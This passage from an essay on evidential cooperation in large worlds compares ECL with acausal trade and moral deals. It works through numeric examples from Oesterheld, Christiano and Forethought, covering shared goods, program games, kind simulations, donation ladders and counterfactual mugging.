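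The gains from swapping favours don't grow in this way. If two people with different values each own a galaxy and value resources in proportion to quantity, they can at best make both galaxies suit both of them almost perfectly, which doubles what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is close to ideal for a hundred value systems at once. The gains in the running case are much larger only because each agent has almost run out of useful things to do for their own values at home.

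The table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each person is 0.999 better off funding copies, so they all do so unless they can bind one another. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, which also force people to pay for things they may not value.

Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one refusal stops the project. If only 90% have to sign, people have a reason to hold back and hope that enough others sign without them.

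Forethought describes a case in which a thousand people each value a dollar of the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on their own copies. Each signatory pays $1 if at least 900 people sign. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as their copies, success would be worth $900 to each person at a cost of $1, but the chance of success is about 0.001%.

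Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails doesn't help much, because free riders hope it succeeds. Someone who expects an offer might also avoid paying by altering their own mind so that they no longer care about the shared good. The organiser would then have no reason to include them, and they would keep their money while others paid for what they used to want. Everyone has this incentive, and if they all act on it, nobody is left to pay. Forethought has looked less closely at contracts with several rounds and doesn't rule them out, but for now it considers taxes the best approach.

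### Funding the shared good without a contract

ECL could solve the problem without taxes or contracts. If an agent spends a dollar on copies of herself, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere spend a dollar on copies of themselves, which she values only if they are exact copies of her. If she spends it on the shared good, that is evidence that they do so too, and she values everything they create. According to Forethought, she should compare how much more she values her own copies with the ratio

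(correlated agents who share her common values) ÷ (correlated agents who share her private values).

In the million-galaxies example, she should fund the shared good if this ratio is above 1,000. For simplicity, the formula counts every correlated agent equally, although strictly each should count in proportion to how strongly it is correlated.

She is no longer tempted to free ride because, like Dennis in the donation game, she can't be an exception. If the agents she is counting on choose as she does, she can't get the 1,000.999 in the table. Agents who reason differently can still benefit from the shared good without contributing, but that gives her no reason to stop contributing. In simulation-based trade, by contrast, a civilisation might free ride because it expects nobody to simulate it.

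ECL can also change what a dictator would do. A person who owned all million galaxies would have nobody to make a deal with. Filling the galaxies with copies would be worth 1,000,000 to that person, and the shared good only 1,000. But suppose 10 billion correlated agents elsewhere value the shared good, and one in every 10,000 of them, or 1 million, is an exact copy of the dictator. If all of them are certain to choose as the dictator does, funding the shared good is ten times better by the dictator's own standards.

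The result depends heavily on how strong the correlations are. If the dictator's influence is still 1 on the exact copies but only 0.01 on everyone else, the ratio falls to about 100, and the dictator should go back to making copies. The earlier case with many art lovers depended on the same comparison between agents who share one's values and agents who don't.

Forethought suggests that the ratio could be enormous, with more than 10³⁰ dollars going to the shared good for each dollar an agent moves away from her own copies. Agents could have a vast number of different genomes, life histories and kinds of mind, and few of them would share one person's private goals. If she cares only about her own consumption, nobody else shares that goal. However, the authors disagree about how closely agents' private values are tied to the way they make decisions. If most agents who decide as she does also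 want what she wants, the ratio is much smaller. A large universe doesn't settle this, because it adds agents to both sides of the ratio.

Forethought is also unsure about its assumption that people value both kinds of good linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as valuable. There is some reason to expect this of very rich people, who would soon satisfy any desires that have diminishing returns. But people today often seem to give a fixed share of their resources to shared causes, and rarely give more when they learn that some charities do a huge amount of good per dollar. If their preferences stay like this, they won't spend more on the shared good when a contract or ECL multiplies the effect of each dollar.

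With linear preferences, coordination works best when many people share power, but other preferences would change what Forethought concludes about sharing power. Suppose each person wants one unit of private goods before anything else, and would still put that unit first if a hundred people coordinated. A dictator with 1,000 units would spend 999 on the shared good, while a hundred people with 10 units each would spend only 900 in total.

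### Green triangles

The ECL model of shared goods looks like moral trade on a cosmic scale. This comparison gets a "yes (kind of)" in the answers to common objections that accompany Chi and Aldred's introduction to ECL, provided that an agent's morality means whatever it values.

They caution that we can affect only our own part of the universe, so we can't help a distant agent who wants to eat ice cream. The need for correlation may further limit which trades are possible. Agents may also want things that nobody would normally call moral. If some distant cooperators strongly value green triangles in our part of the universe because they find them funny, ECL gives us a reason to make green triangles, though it would be a stretch to call that a moral trade.

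Ord's definition covers some trades with people who have no moral stake. If Victoria paid someone to become a vegetarian, Ord would call this a mixed moral trade because she would gain morally and the other person would gain money. An agreement to make triangles for someone who finds them funny, in return for less suffering, would be similar.

The lack of an agreement seems a more important difference than the nature of the triangles. Victoria and Paul each owe the other something, and either can complain or end the deal if the other stops. The suffering reducer has promised nothing to anyone. If she learns that her choice is no longer evidence about the choices of others, ECL gives her no reason to continue, and she breaks no promise by stopping. ECL produces gains in the same way as moral trade, since agents do more for values they can serve easily, but each agent's reason to contribute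 is the evidence her choice provides rather than a deal.

### How much each value system counts

Many deals would usually leave both parties better off, and which one they choose depends on how they negotiate. Ord mentions independent senators who hold the balance of power and support the government's bills in return for a policy they care strongly about. Such a senator can win large concessions for a view that hardly anyone else holds, because the government needs the vote.

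Under ECL, the weight someone's values receive depends on how common those values are among distant cooperators, how much those cooperators can do, and how closely their decisions are correlated with ours. Holding the deciding vote here doesn't add weight, so the senator's view should receive little if it is rare among those cooperators. A view with no political support on Earth could receive a lot.

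Oesterheld argues that more widely held values should count for more because each agent who holds them needs a reason to take part. If art had the same weight whether one agent or a thousand contributed on its behalf, an art lover who knew that another was already contributing might gain nothing for art by joining. Each value system's gains should therefore be roughly proportional to the resources its holders contribute.

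Power therefore still matters in ECL. Oesterheld acknowledges that a billionaire who cooperates superrationally would count for far more than a beggar who does, which most people would consider unethical as a moral principle. But the power that matters here is the ability to help, added up across all the places where holders of a value system live. It doesn't include the ability to hold out for better terms from a particular partner.

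Spang thinks that in a fair compromise on moral questions, people with more to lose should concede less. Neither hard bargaining nor ECL guarantees this. A desperate person may have to accept poor terms in a negotiation, and may receive no weight in ECL if their decisions aren't correlated with anyone else's.

The two approaches also treat an agent's own values differently. A bargainer gives up as little as the other side will accept. Oesterheld describes a large group of perfectly correlated agents, each choosing whether to create value for itself or for a few randomly chosen members. Suppose each can create 5 units for itself or 3 units for each of two others. Because they all choose alike, each can expect to receive 6 units if it gives, so it should give. Each agent gives its own values no special priority when choosing, even though it acts only to advance them.

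New information can improve someone's bargaining position, but Oesterheld argues that it shouldn't change the weights in ECL. Suppose two correlated agents will soon control a cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. The machine is equally likely to make either flavour. Each agent can then send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other.

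A cake is worth 2 to an agent if it is their favourite flavour and 1 if it isn't. The table shows what each agent can expect before they know which flavour the machine makes.

| Policy | Expected value for each agent |
|---|---|
| Each keeps their own cake | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 |

Both should therefore want the cake to go to whoever likes its flavour more. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover will get nothing and may want to change the weights. But if both agents adjust the weights whenever they learn the flavour, they end up sending cake to each other and lose the better policy. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should fix their weights in advance, as an updateless agent would. He doubts that the weights would change much in practice, because only reliable information about the whole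 multiverse would justify a large change.

### When only one player follows ECL

ECL can also recommend compromise between people on Earth, even if some of them have never heard of ECL. Oesterheld starts with a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two-button game (3, 2, 1 and 0). Suppose that both players' value systems are equally common among distant cooperators, and that player 1 follows ECL but player 2 doesn't. Player 1 therefore gives both value systems equal weight and tries to maximise the sum of the two payoffs. The table lists that sum first and player 2's own payoff second.

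| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1 now does better by cooperating whatever player 2 does. Any return comes from distant agents, not from player 2.

Whether player 1 should cooperate depends on the weight given to player 2's values, not on player 2's bargaining skill. By cooperating, player 1 gives up 1 unit to provide 2 units for player 2's values. If those values count for less than half as much as player 1's own because few distant cooperators hold them, player 1 should defect in a one-off game.

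Someone with no stake in the game can have a similar reason to promote cooperation. An outsider who follows ECL and gives both players' values equal weight would count mutual cooperation as worth 4, cooperation by one player as 3 and mutual defection as 2, so they would try to persuade either player to cooperate. This could be a motive for the onlooker in Ord's story who suggests that Rebecca and Christopher send their money to Oxfam. If people who follow ECL are evenly divided on an issue, Oesterheld suggests that none of them should spend resources fighting over it.

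But in some games, persuading only one side can do harm. If a lone cooperator lost 2 units instead of getting nothing, the total would be 1, which is worse than the 2 from mutual defection. The outsider should then try to arrange an agreement that binds both players, or leave them alone.

Repeated play gives player 1 a reason to be less forgiving. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 will always defect, getting 3 in every round instead of 2. Player 1 would value each of those rounds at 3, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. Always cooperating therefore lets player 2 exploit player 1 and produces less for the two value systems together.

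Suppose player 1 instead answers each defection by defecting in the next round. If player 2 defects once and then returns to cooperating, player 2 gets 3 and then 0, compared with 4 for cooperating in both rounds. If player 2 understands this and expects the game to continue, player 2 has a reason to cooperate. Player 1 loses little by punishing if it works. When player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, their payoffs total 3, the same as when player 2 defects and player 1 cooperates.

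If player 2 keeps defecting anyway, each round of punishment reduces the total from 3 to 2, so player 1 has to judge whether punishment is likely to change player 2's behaviour. Oesterheld thinks player 1 might punish defection to some extent, but leaves open what the best strategy for the repeated game is.

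## Whether similarity and prediction are one mechanism or two

The suffering reducer could have either of two reasons to think that the art lover is more likely to help if she does. He may decide in much the same way as she does, or he may predict her choice and respond to it. Writers on this subject disagree about whether these reasons are distinct.

### Rival classifications

Oesterheld suggested in 2017 that superrationality might count as a special case of acausal trade. If acausal traders model each other and each helps only if the other does, their policies correlate their choices. Superrational agents' choices are already correlated because they reason alike, so they don't need to model each other and they avoid the endless regress of doing so. But Oesterheld also says that what people usually call acausal trade works by a different mechanism. He recommends superrational reasoning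 to humans, whereas most writers discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs.

A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* would treat acausal trade as a special case of superrationality, rather than the reverse. This makes sense if superrationality covers every choice that relies on correlation, since prediction is one way a correlation can arise.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that the two are typically different. A reply to the commenter suggests that ECL uses the correlation between two agents' decisions, while acausal trade uses the correlation between one agent's decision and the other's prediction of it. Its writer doubts that this difference is fundamental but thinks it matters in practice.

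Part of the disagreement is about what "acausal trade" means. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *acausal trade*, traders cooperate because each knows that the other can predict its behaviour very well. But the entry also covers Hofstadter's superrationality and his game for twenty players, who don't need detailed predictions of each other. Superrationality is a kind of acausal trade if the term is that broad, but not if it means only trade through prediction.

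Christiano thinks neither similarity nor prediction is a case of the other. He later regretted calling one of his three reasons "correlation", because prediction also produces correlation, and said "similarity" would have been a better name. He considers similarity and prediction the most important ways for two people's choices to be correlated, but doesn't claim they are the only ones.

A critic objected that prediction isn't a clear category. If someone is kind by nature because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, their kindness is a sort of prediction about the next stranger, even though they never deliberately predict anything. The critic considered using a cutoff in time, so that whatever the agents knew before it counts as background correlation and any later thinking counts as prediction, but wasn't satisfied with that.

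Christiano replied that meeting kind people doesn't by itself explain why anyone would become kind. Perhaps the ancestors met people who were kind only in certain conditions, and became kind in those same conditions. He would call this reciprocity, even if it is now an instinct, because the link arose from pressure to predict when others would be kind. On this view, reciprocity depends on how the link between two choices arose and doesn't require anyone to make a conscious prediction now.

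### Can a correlation survive reasoning about it?

The commenter's main argument for merging the two ideas is that ECL has a regress of its own. Suppose the suffering reducer knows that she and the art lover usually decide alike. She then starts thinking about ECL, but he never does. Her new reasoning may break the correlation she is trying to use, because it may lead her to a choice unrelated to his.

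To avoid this, each of them needs grounds for thinking that their current reasoning, including the part about correlation, still matches the other's. The commenter expects that working out a stable answer would look much like two acausal traders predicting each other.

The first part of this argument is right, since a choice is evidence only about agents who might act for the same reasons. Oesterheld thinks people are fairly good at judging which reasons carry over from one case to another. If Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left, we expect Bob, who has injured his left arm, to bandage his own arm with his right hand, not Anna's arm. But nobody has an exact method for judging this. Oesterheld compares the problem to identifying the principle behind an action, which Kant's ethics requires and which nobody knows how to do precisely either.

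Still, a correlation can weaken without disappearing. Let t be the chance that the art lover has also thought ECL through. Suppose that if he has, he is 80% likely to choose as she does, and if he hasn't, her choice is no evidence about his. Her influence on him is then (0.8 − 0.2)t, or 0.6t. In the running case, this has to be above 0.01 for helping to be worthwhile, so she should help if t is more than 1/60, or about 1.7%.

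This calculation doesn't include any prediction by the art lover, who could have no beliefs about her at all. She has to estimate how agents who get this far in their reasoning tend to decide, and her estimate has to remain true once she acts on it. Acausal trade adds a loop, because what the art lover does depends on what he predicts she will do.

The reply to the commenter makes a similar point with a rock. Suppose an evidential reasoner wants a distant rock to fall and believes it is more likely to fall if they take one action than if they take another, although neither action affects the rock. They then have a reason to take the first action, even though the rock predicts nothing and nobody could trade acausally with it.

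The writer admits that this would be weird to believe. The example also shows less about ECL than it might seem to, because a rock isn't similar to the agent either. It proves that evidential reasoning can work without prediction, but real cooperators may still have to think about each other's reasoning. The reply accepts that a cooperator will often take into account the other agent's belief that she is more likely to cooperate if it cooperates.

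The same writer tentatively suggests that the two kinds of cooperation are recursive in different places. In acausal trade, the art lover's policy is to help if he predicts that she helps, so the policy itself refers to her choice. Under ECL, her policy can simply be to help, and she considers other agents only when deciding whether to adopt it. The writer was highly sceptical of this distinction, but it fits the program games. FairBot has to evaluate its opponent every time it runs, whereas a program that always cooperates doesn't, even if its programmer chose it because similar programmers would choose the same.

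Another comment raises the harder problem of whether agents' decisions stay correlated once they face particular choices. ECL's proponents hope that agents with very different options can all make one general commitment to serve everyone's values. But when a cooperator later faces a particular choice, she knows that her decision comes from thinking about that choice. Her decision may then be evidence only about agents in the same situation, not about everyone who considered the general commitment.

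The remaining correlations may also be mostly with agents who share one's values. DiGiovanni suspects this is true for humans, early AIs and probably advanced superintelligences. Such agents have little to gain by trading favours with each other. This would be a serious problem for ECL, but it wouldn't make ECL a form of acausal trade.

### Removing prediction, then similarity

Testing whether an agent still has a reason to help when either similarity or prediction is removed is more useful here than arguing over which idea contains the other. In the first case, the other agent gets no information about this agent and forms no expectations about it. In the second, the other agent does predict this agent, but the two decide in unrelated ways.

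An evidential reasoner has a reason to cooperate with an exact copy because the two are similar, even if neither predicts the other. If it instead faces an art lover who helps only if he predicts help in return, its reason to cooperate depends on his prediction and doesn't require similarity. In program games, FairBot also needs prediction but not similarity, since it can cooperate with a program that works quite differently. The exact-match program from the 1980s needs both, because it has to read its opponent's code and find that it matches its own.

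### A choice that many players mirror

Christiano expects most of the incentive to cooperate to come from several reasons acting together. In his wormhole game, each cooperator accepts a 1% risk of death and each defector imposes a 2% risk on the other player. If pairs of strangers play this game all over a very large universe, one player's choice is slight evidence about many other players' choices, so if that player cooperates, somewhat more people cooperate everywhere. The extra cooperators take on the 1% risk, and the people they play against avoid the 2% risk.

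Let K be how much our player cares about another player's survival, and C how much likelier that other player is to cooperate if ours does. Writing E for the average over all players, Christiano's condition for cooperating is

2 × E[C] × E[K] > E[C × K].

Dividing both sides by E[C] simplifies the condition. Our player should cooperate if twice their average concern for the people who benefit is more than their average concern for the people who lose out. As with the million art lovers, shrinking every C by the same factor wouldn't change whether the player should cooperate in a large enough population.

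For example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 players closely resemble ours. Our player's cooperation raises the chance that each of these 100 cooperates by 5 percentage points, and the chance that each of the other 900 does by 1 point. That adds 5 cooperators from the similar players and 9 from the rest. The table compares two players who have this influence but care about different people.

| | Fairly impartial player | Selfish player |
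|---|---|---|
| Concern for similar players | 0.6 | 1 |
| Concern for everyone else | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average concern for the extra cooperators | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Twice the average concern for those who benefit | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Should cooperate? | Yes | No |

The selfish player cares only about people like themselves, who bear much of the loss and receive only a tenth of the gain. Christiano concludes that impartial players may have a strong reason to cooperate even if their values differ greatly, while selfish players have a much weaker one. Most people are somewhere in between.

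In a small universe, the player's own risk matters much more. Suppose there are only 1,000 players, and ours neither influences nor cares about the others. If the player cooperates, that adds only one cooperator, the player. The player's concern for their own survival is 1, but their average concern for those who benefit is only 0.001, so they should defect.

Christiano calls this combination of correlation and kindness ECL. Commenters objected that an agent who wanted only paperclips could have a reason to cooperate through ECL without caring whether anybody survived. Christiano agreed that ECL requires caring about what happens far away. The suffering reducer cares about that, though she has no kindness towards the art lover or his art. Nobody in this version of the game predicts anything, so the reason to cooperate comes from similarity and from caring about what happens beyond one's own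 surroundings.

### A partner who knows only what sort of person you are

Christiano then adds a partner who is bad at prediction. The partner can tell only that the player belongs to some group, such as people who overthink things. The partner is more willing to cooperate with people who seem likely to cooperate.

Suppose a million players fit this description, and each faces a partner of this kind. If only one of them changed their mind, the group's rate of cooperation would change by one in a million. But one player's choice is evidence about the rest of the group. If that evidence raises each member's probability of cooperating by one percentage point on average, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10,000. Partners who judge the group accurately will then be one percentage point more confident that each member will cooperate.

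The 10,000 extra cooperators each accept a 1% risk of death, so about 100 of them die. If the partners become one percentage point more likely to cooperate in return, 10,000 more partners cooperate. Each spares a member of the group a 2% risk of death, which saves about 200 lives. Leaving aside any concern for the partners, a player who cares equally about everyone in the group should cooperate.

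If the partners become only 0.4 points more likely to cooperate, their response saves about 80 lives, fewer than the 100 lost by cooperating, so the player should defect. The break-even increase is 0.5 points. The size of the player's influence on the group again makes no difference.

The partner's knowledge of the player can help. If the player is impartial and the partner knows this, the relevant group consists of impartial people, so those who give something up tend to matter to the player about as much as those who benefit. This knowledge helps selfish players much less, because they still care most about the people who are most like them.

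This argument assumes that the partner has accurate beliefs about the group, though the partner may not know who the player is. Christiano considers this assumption especially shaky. If the partner misjudges people who overthink things, 10,000 more of them could cooperate without the partner expecting it. Christiano finds the assumption more plausible for updateless players, who haven't yet taken account of whatever shaped the partner's beliefs. He also thinks there is a good chance the whole picture is wrong.

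Without prediction, the partners can't respond to the group, so the reason disappears. Without similarity, the player alone bears the 1% risk. If the partners respond fully, their slightly higher expectations still reduce the group's total risk by 2 percentage points, but that reduction is spread over a million people. Taking the risk is then worthwhile only if the player cares about the others, on average, more than half as much as about themselves. With similarity, caring a tenth as much about everyone else would be enough, because the other members of the group would bear nearly all of the risk as well as receiving the benefit.

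### Programs that can see how different they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program's only input is a number that measures, with some random error, how different the two programs are, so neither has access to the other's code.

In the paper's simplest example, cooperating gives the other player 3 units and defecting gives oneself 1 unit. Each program has a threshold and sees a number equal to the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

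If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so their program cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's program cooperates 90% of the time. The player who lowered their threshold gains 0.2 by defecting more often but loses 0.3 because the other program cooperates less, and ends up with 2.9. So neither player wants to lower their threshold. With the smaller benefit of 2 from the button game, the gain and the loss would be equal.

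The paper proves that, with the right measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum that the other could hold them to. The measure can be as crude as a signal that is 0 for "similar" and 1 for "different". Programs that read each other's full code can sustain the same outcomes.

This range includes some very unequal outcomes. A second theorem rules these out for games like the prisoner's dilemma, where both players have the same options and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. It requires the measure to treat both players alike, rate copies as the least different, and reveal little about programs that are very different. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. The main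 idea is that a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate like this. It uses a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. The networks took turns adjusting to maximize their own payoffs against each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.257. Random networks don't already cooperate with similar opponents, and a network gains by doing so only if its opponent already does.

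In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After this training, the networks cooperated almost fully. They lost some of that cooperation as they adjusted to each other, and 26 of the runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two networks' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

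This kind of cooperation depends on similarity, but it isn't ECL. The programmers can reason causally, because changing one program changes the number that the other receives. If the number were always the same, the only equilibria would be those of the original game, so both programs would defect. The number isn't a prediction of what the opponent will do, but like a prediction, it lets one program respond to facts about the other. If removing prediction means removing this information too, cooperation needs both prediction and similarity.

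### Kind simulations

Some arguments involving simulations are not about prediction. In one, proposed by Paul Almond and discussed by Oesterheld, a civilisation could run many simulations and treat the inhabitants kindly, perhaps protecting them from catastrophes or giving them an afterlife. Its choice would be evidence that similar civilisations do the same, including any that might be simulating it. A civilisation without enough computing power could start by setting up a legal body to run the simulations later.

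The same reasoning could be an argument against running simulations. If life in a simulation is likely to be bad, a civilisation that decides not to create any has evidence that others decide the same, and therefore that it is less likely to be simulated itself. Oesterheld notes that this effect may be negligible if each civilisation can run enormous numbers of simulations. Suppose half of 1,000 unsimulated civilisations run a million simulations each. More than 99.999% of all civilisations are then simulated, and that would still be true if only 40% of the unsimulated ones ran simulations.

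This objection is weaker against kind simulations. If a civilisation's kindness is evidence that 60% of simulators are kind instead of 50%, its own chance of kind treatment rises by nearly ten percentage points. This increase matters mainly to those who care what happens to themselves or their copies.

In Almond's proposal, simulators are kind to the civilisations they simulate because they reason the same way those civilisations do. They don't have to watch or reward the civilisations' behaviour, so the argument requires similarity but not prediction. A causal reasoner would have no reason to act on this argument, since being kind to its own simulations has no effect on its simulators.

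A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* describes a different version, in which simulators are generous only to civilisations they see treating their own simulations generously. A civilisation that might be simulated could earn a reward by behaving generously, even from simulators who think nothing like it. The possible reward is also an ordinary causal reason to be kind, much like the reason to cooperate in the joint simulations described earlier. The participant wasn't sure whether we could reach such an arrangement.

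### Norms instead of individual trades

In 2023, Critch argued that people who think about acausal trade pay too much attention to pairs of civilisations simulating each other. Arguments and proofs about other agents take much less computation than simulating them. A civilisation could also do better by producing things that many others value than by looking for individual partners. Besides trading, civilisations could help settle which norms they all follow, and refuse some kinds of trade.

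Critch compares this to moral philosophy, in which people reason about how everyone should behave and know that others are doing the same. Payor's lemma shows how such reasoning can reach a conclusion, even though it seems circular. Let x be the statement that a civilisation supports a certain norm. Suppose its rule is to support the norm if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true".

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" is also true.
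2. Anyone who had a proof of x could therefore extend it into a proof of that longer statement.
3. By the civilisation's rule, such a proof would lead it to support the norm. So if x is provable, x is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have now proved the longer statement, so the civilisation supports the norm.

Critch suspects that many widely shared norms involve respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a national border. One such norm is that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and follow these norms automatically.

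A reviewer agreed that abstract reasoning matters more in practice than literal simulation, but found other parts of the argument less convincing. Human moral philosophy may reflect peculiarities of our species, and other civilisations may have norms we would never guess, such as a norm against logarithmic spirals if most of them hated spirals. Searching for proofs is also impractical, and the reviewer doubted that results about programs like FairBot would extend to more realistic agents.

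Whether Critch's norms rely on similarity or prediction depends on why a civilisation follows them. If it follows a norm because an argument convinces it, and takes this as evidence that the same argument convinces others, it is reasoning as in ECL. If it follows the norm because others would predict a violation and refuse to trade, it is responding to their predictions. One commenter asked whether Critch's proposal was simply ECL, and suggested that simulations serve to create correlations between agents who would otherwise be uncorrelated. This fits Oesterheld's description of acausal trade. Such agents may be far more numerous than those who already reason alike.

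### What the test shows about each case

The table applies the test to agents who accept evidential reasoning, or to the people who choose the programs. In the "prediction" column, the other party also loses any direct observations or measurements it could respond to.

| Case | Reason to help without prediction? | Reason to help without similarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Game against a copy | Yes | No |
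| ECL with many distant agents | Yes | No |
| Art lover who helps if he predicts help | No | Yes |
| Christiano's weak predictor | No | Only with enough concern for the group |
| Programs that see how different they are | No | No |
| Almond's kind simulations | Yes | No |
| Simulators who reward kindness they see | No | Yes |
| Norms that an argument supports | Yes | No |
| Norms that others enforce by refusing trade | No | Yes |
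| The rock | Yes | Yes |

Since each mechanism can work without the other, Christiano's classification fits these cases better than either account that merges the two. The rock example shows that the two mechanisms don't cover every possible correlation, as Christiano also says.

The test is harder to apply when similarity makes a prediction accurate. The art lover might predict the suffering reducer's choice by asking what he would do in her place. If they stopped being alike, his predictions would get worse, unless he had another way to understand her. She also has to avoid counting this link twice when she adds up her reasons to help. If he helps because he has predicted her choice, she should count that under prediction, even though he based the prediction on what he would do himself.

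## What each kind of cooperation requires agents to know and check

The suffering reducer needs different information depending on why she expects the art lover to help. If he decides as she does, she only needs a rough idea of what agents who reason like her tend to want. If he helps because he predicts her, he has to know a lot about her in particular, and she needs reason to think that he acts on his predictions. Under a contract, each must be able to tell whether the other has kept it.

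| | Moral deal | Acausal trade | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must know about him | What he wants and whether he keeps promises | What he wants and whether he rewards predicted help | What agents who reason as she does tend to want |
| What he must know about her | What she wants and whether she keeps promises | What she wants and whether she will help | What agents who reason as he does tend to want |
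| What she checks afterwards | Whether he did his part | Nothing | Nothing |
| How she might cheat | By appearing to cooperate | By misleading his prediction | She has nobody to deceive |

Agents don't need exact knowledge of each other's values. Oesterheld points out that most people can't describe even their own values in detail, yet they help each other. Agents don't all need the same knowledge either. In a universe with very simple laws of physics, the idea of other universes might seem an unnecessary complication, so its inhabitants might cooperate only with each other. Oesterheld thinks people in more complicated universes should help them anyway. The helpers probably have blind spots too, and would like help from agents they have never thought of.

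### Knowing his mind and knowing his choice

Some knowledge about a partner weakens the case for ECL. Suppose the suffering reducer thinks the art lover is 50% likely to help and 80% likely to make the same choice she does. He is then 80% likely to help if she helps and 20% likely if she doesn't, so her influence on him is 60 percentage points. Before she decides, a forecaster who is right 99% of the time, whatever she chooses, tells her that he will help. The chance that he helps is now 99.7% if she helps and 96.1% if she doesn't, so her influence has dropped to less than four percentage points.

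| Forecaster's accuracy | Her influence on the art lover | Above the threshold of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.6 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.28 | Yes |
| 99% | 0.036 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | No |

In the game with two buttons, where the threshold is 0.5, even the 90% forecaster would be enough to make her defect.

The numbers are the same if the forecaster says he will refuse. Oesterheld makes this point about the postal worker's game, where players who heard that all the others had cooperated would still have reason to defect. Adapting a line from Paul Almond, Oesterheld summarizes the point as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

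If she studies how the art lover reasons, she may work out what he will choose. Her own choice would then give her no new evidence about his, just as if she had seen a forecast.

Studying a trading partner is less dangerous, because his choice depends on hers. If an art lover helps only when he predicts that she will help, she can't tell what he will do until she knows what she will do, however closely she studies him. Learning about his policy can also make trade more attractive. The earlier calculation assumed a 10% chance that he had a model of her and a 20% chance that he acted on it, which made her influence 0.008, too little. If she discovers that he acts on such predictions 90% of the time, her influence rises to 0.036.

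Knowledge can undermine trade too. If she found out that he had already relieved the suffering, an ordinary evidential reasoner in her position would keep her unit, just as one would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if both were transparent. But some knowledge helps ECL. If she learns which agents reason as she does, she knows whose choices her own is evidence about, without knowing what they chose.

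Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers an evidential reasoner who designs a successor to act on her behalf. Under assumptions that include ruling out prediction, she would want the successor to find out which agents she was correlated with when she designed it, and then to benefit them. The successor can safely learn things that would have weakened her own reason to cooperate, because her choice of design has already served as evidence about what similar agents build. A successor following the usual updateless policy would rely on her original beliefs about these correlations instead of what it learns about them.

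### The donation ladder with known positions

In the donation ladder, each player on a long list either keeps $2 or gives $5 to the next player. Players who don't know their positions have good reason to give. Oesterheld shows how that reason can fail if they know their positions.

Suppose there are 100 players. No. 1 has nobody above to receive anything from, so No. 1 keeps the $2. No. 2 can work this out and expects nothing from No. 1 whether or not No. 2 gives, so No. 2 keeps the $2 too. No. 3 predicts this and does the same, and so on down the list. No. 42 is in almost the same situation as No. 41 and would gladly have given, but refuses after working out what the 41 players above will do. Everyone ends up with $2. If they had all given, No. 1 would have got nothing and the other 99 would have got $5 each.

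Players might avoid this problem by reasoning less far. Oesterheld suggests that No. 1 can't help noticing that nobody is above them, and perhaps No. 2 can't ignore that either, but players further down might reason only that the person above them is in a similar position and will probably make the same choice. If No. 42 stops reasoning there, players with similar numbers probably do too. This seems fragile, since it depends on players not finishing an argument they may already know.

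Updateless players have a more reliable solution. Before anyone learns their number, each player has a 99% chance of having somebody above them, so a policy of giving is worth $4.95 on average and a policy of keeping is worth $2. An updateless player therefore gives in every position, and No. 2 no longer has to worry that No. 1 will selfishly keep the money. No. 1 bears the cost, giving up $2 and getting nothing.

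Oesterheld defends such sacrifices with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you receive $10,000, but only if the predictor expects that you would have paid on tails. Someone who could commit before the toss to paying on tails would gain $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, an ordinary evidential reasoner keeps the $100, while an updateless one pays.

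This defence works best for agents who adopted the policy early enough. Oesterheld accepts that a No. 1 who isn't already updateless does better by keeping the money once she knows her position. Some arguments for paying don't depend on an earlier commitment, but he considers them more complicated and less well established.

Civilisations could face the same problem with power. If they all displayed their strength, the strongest would discover that it had nothing to fear and, unless it was updateless, no reason to be friendly. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide for this reason. A civilisation that hides has some evidence that others do too, and if they all hide, nobody knows who is strongest. In ECL, distance also keeps civilisations from learning who is strongest, as long as none can work out its own rank by other means.

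### Cheating when nobody is watching

Deals reward the appearance of cooperation. Oesterheld gives the example of governments that celebrate international agreements even when these achieve little.

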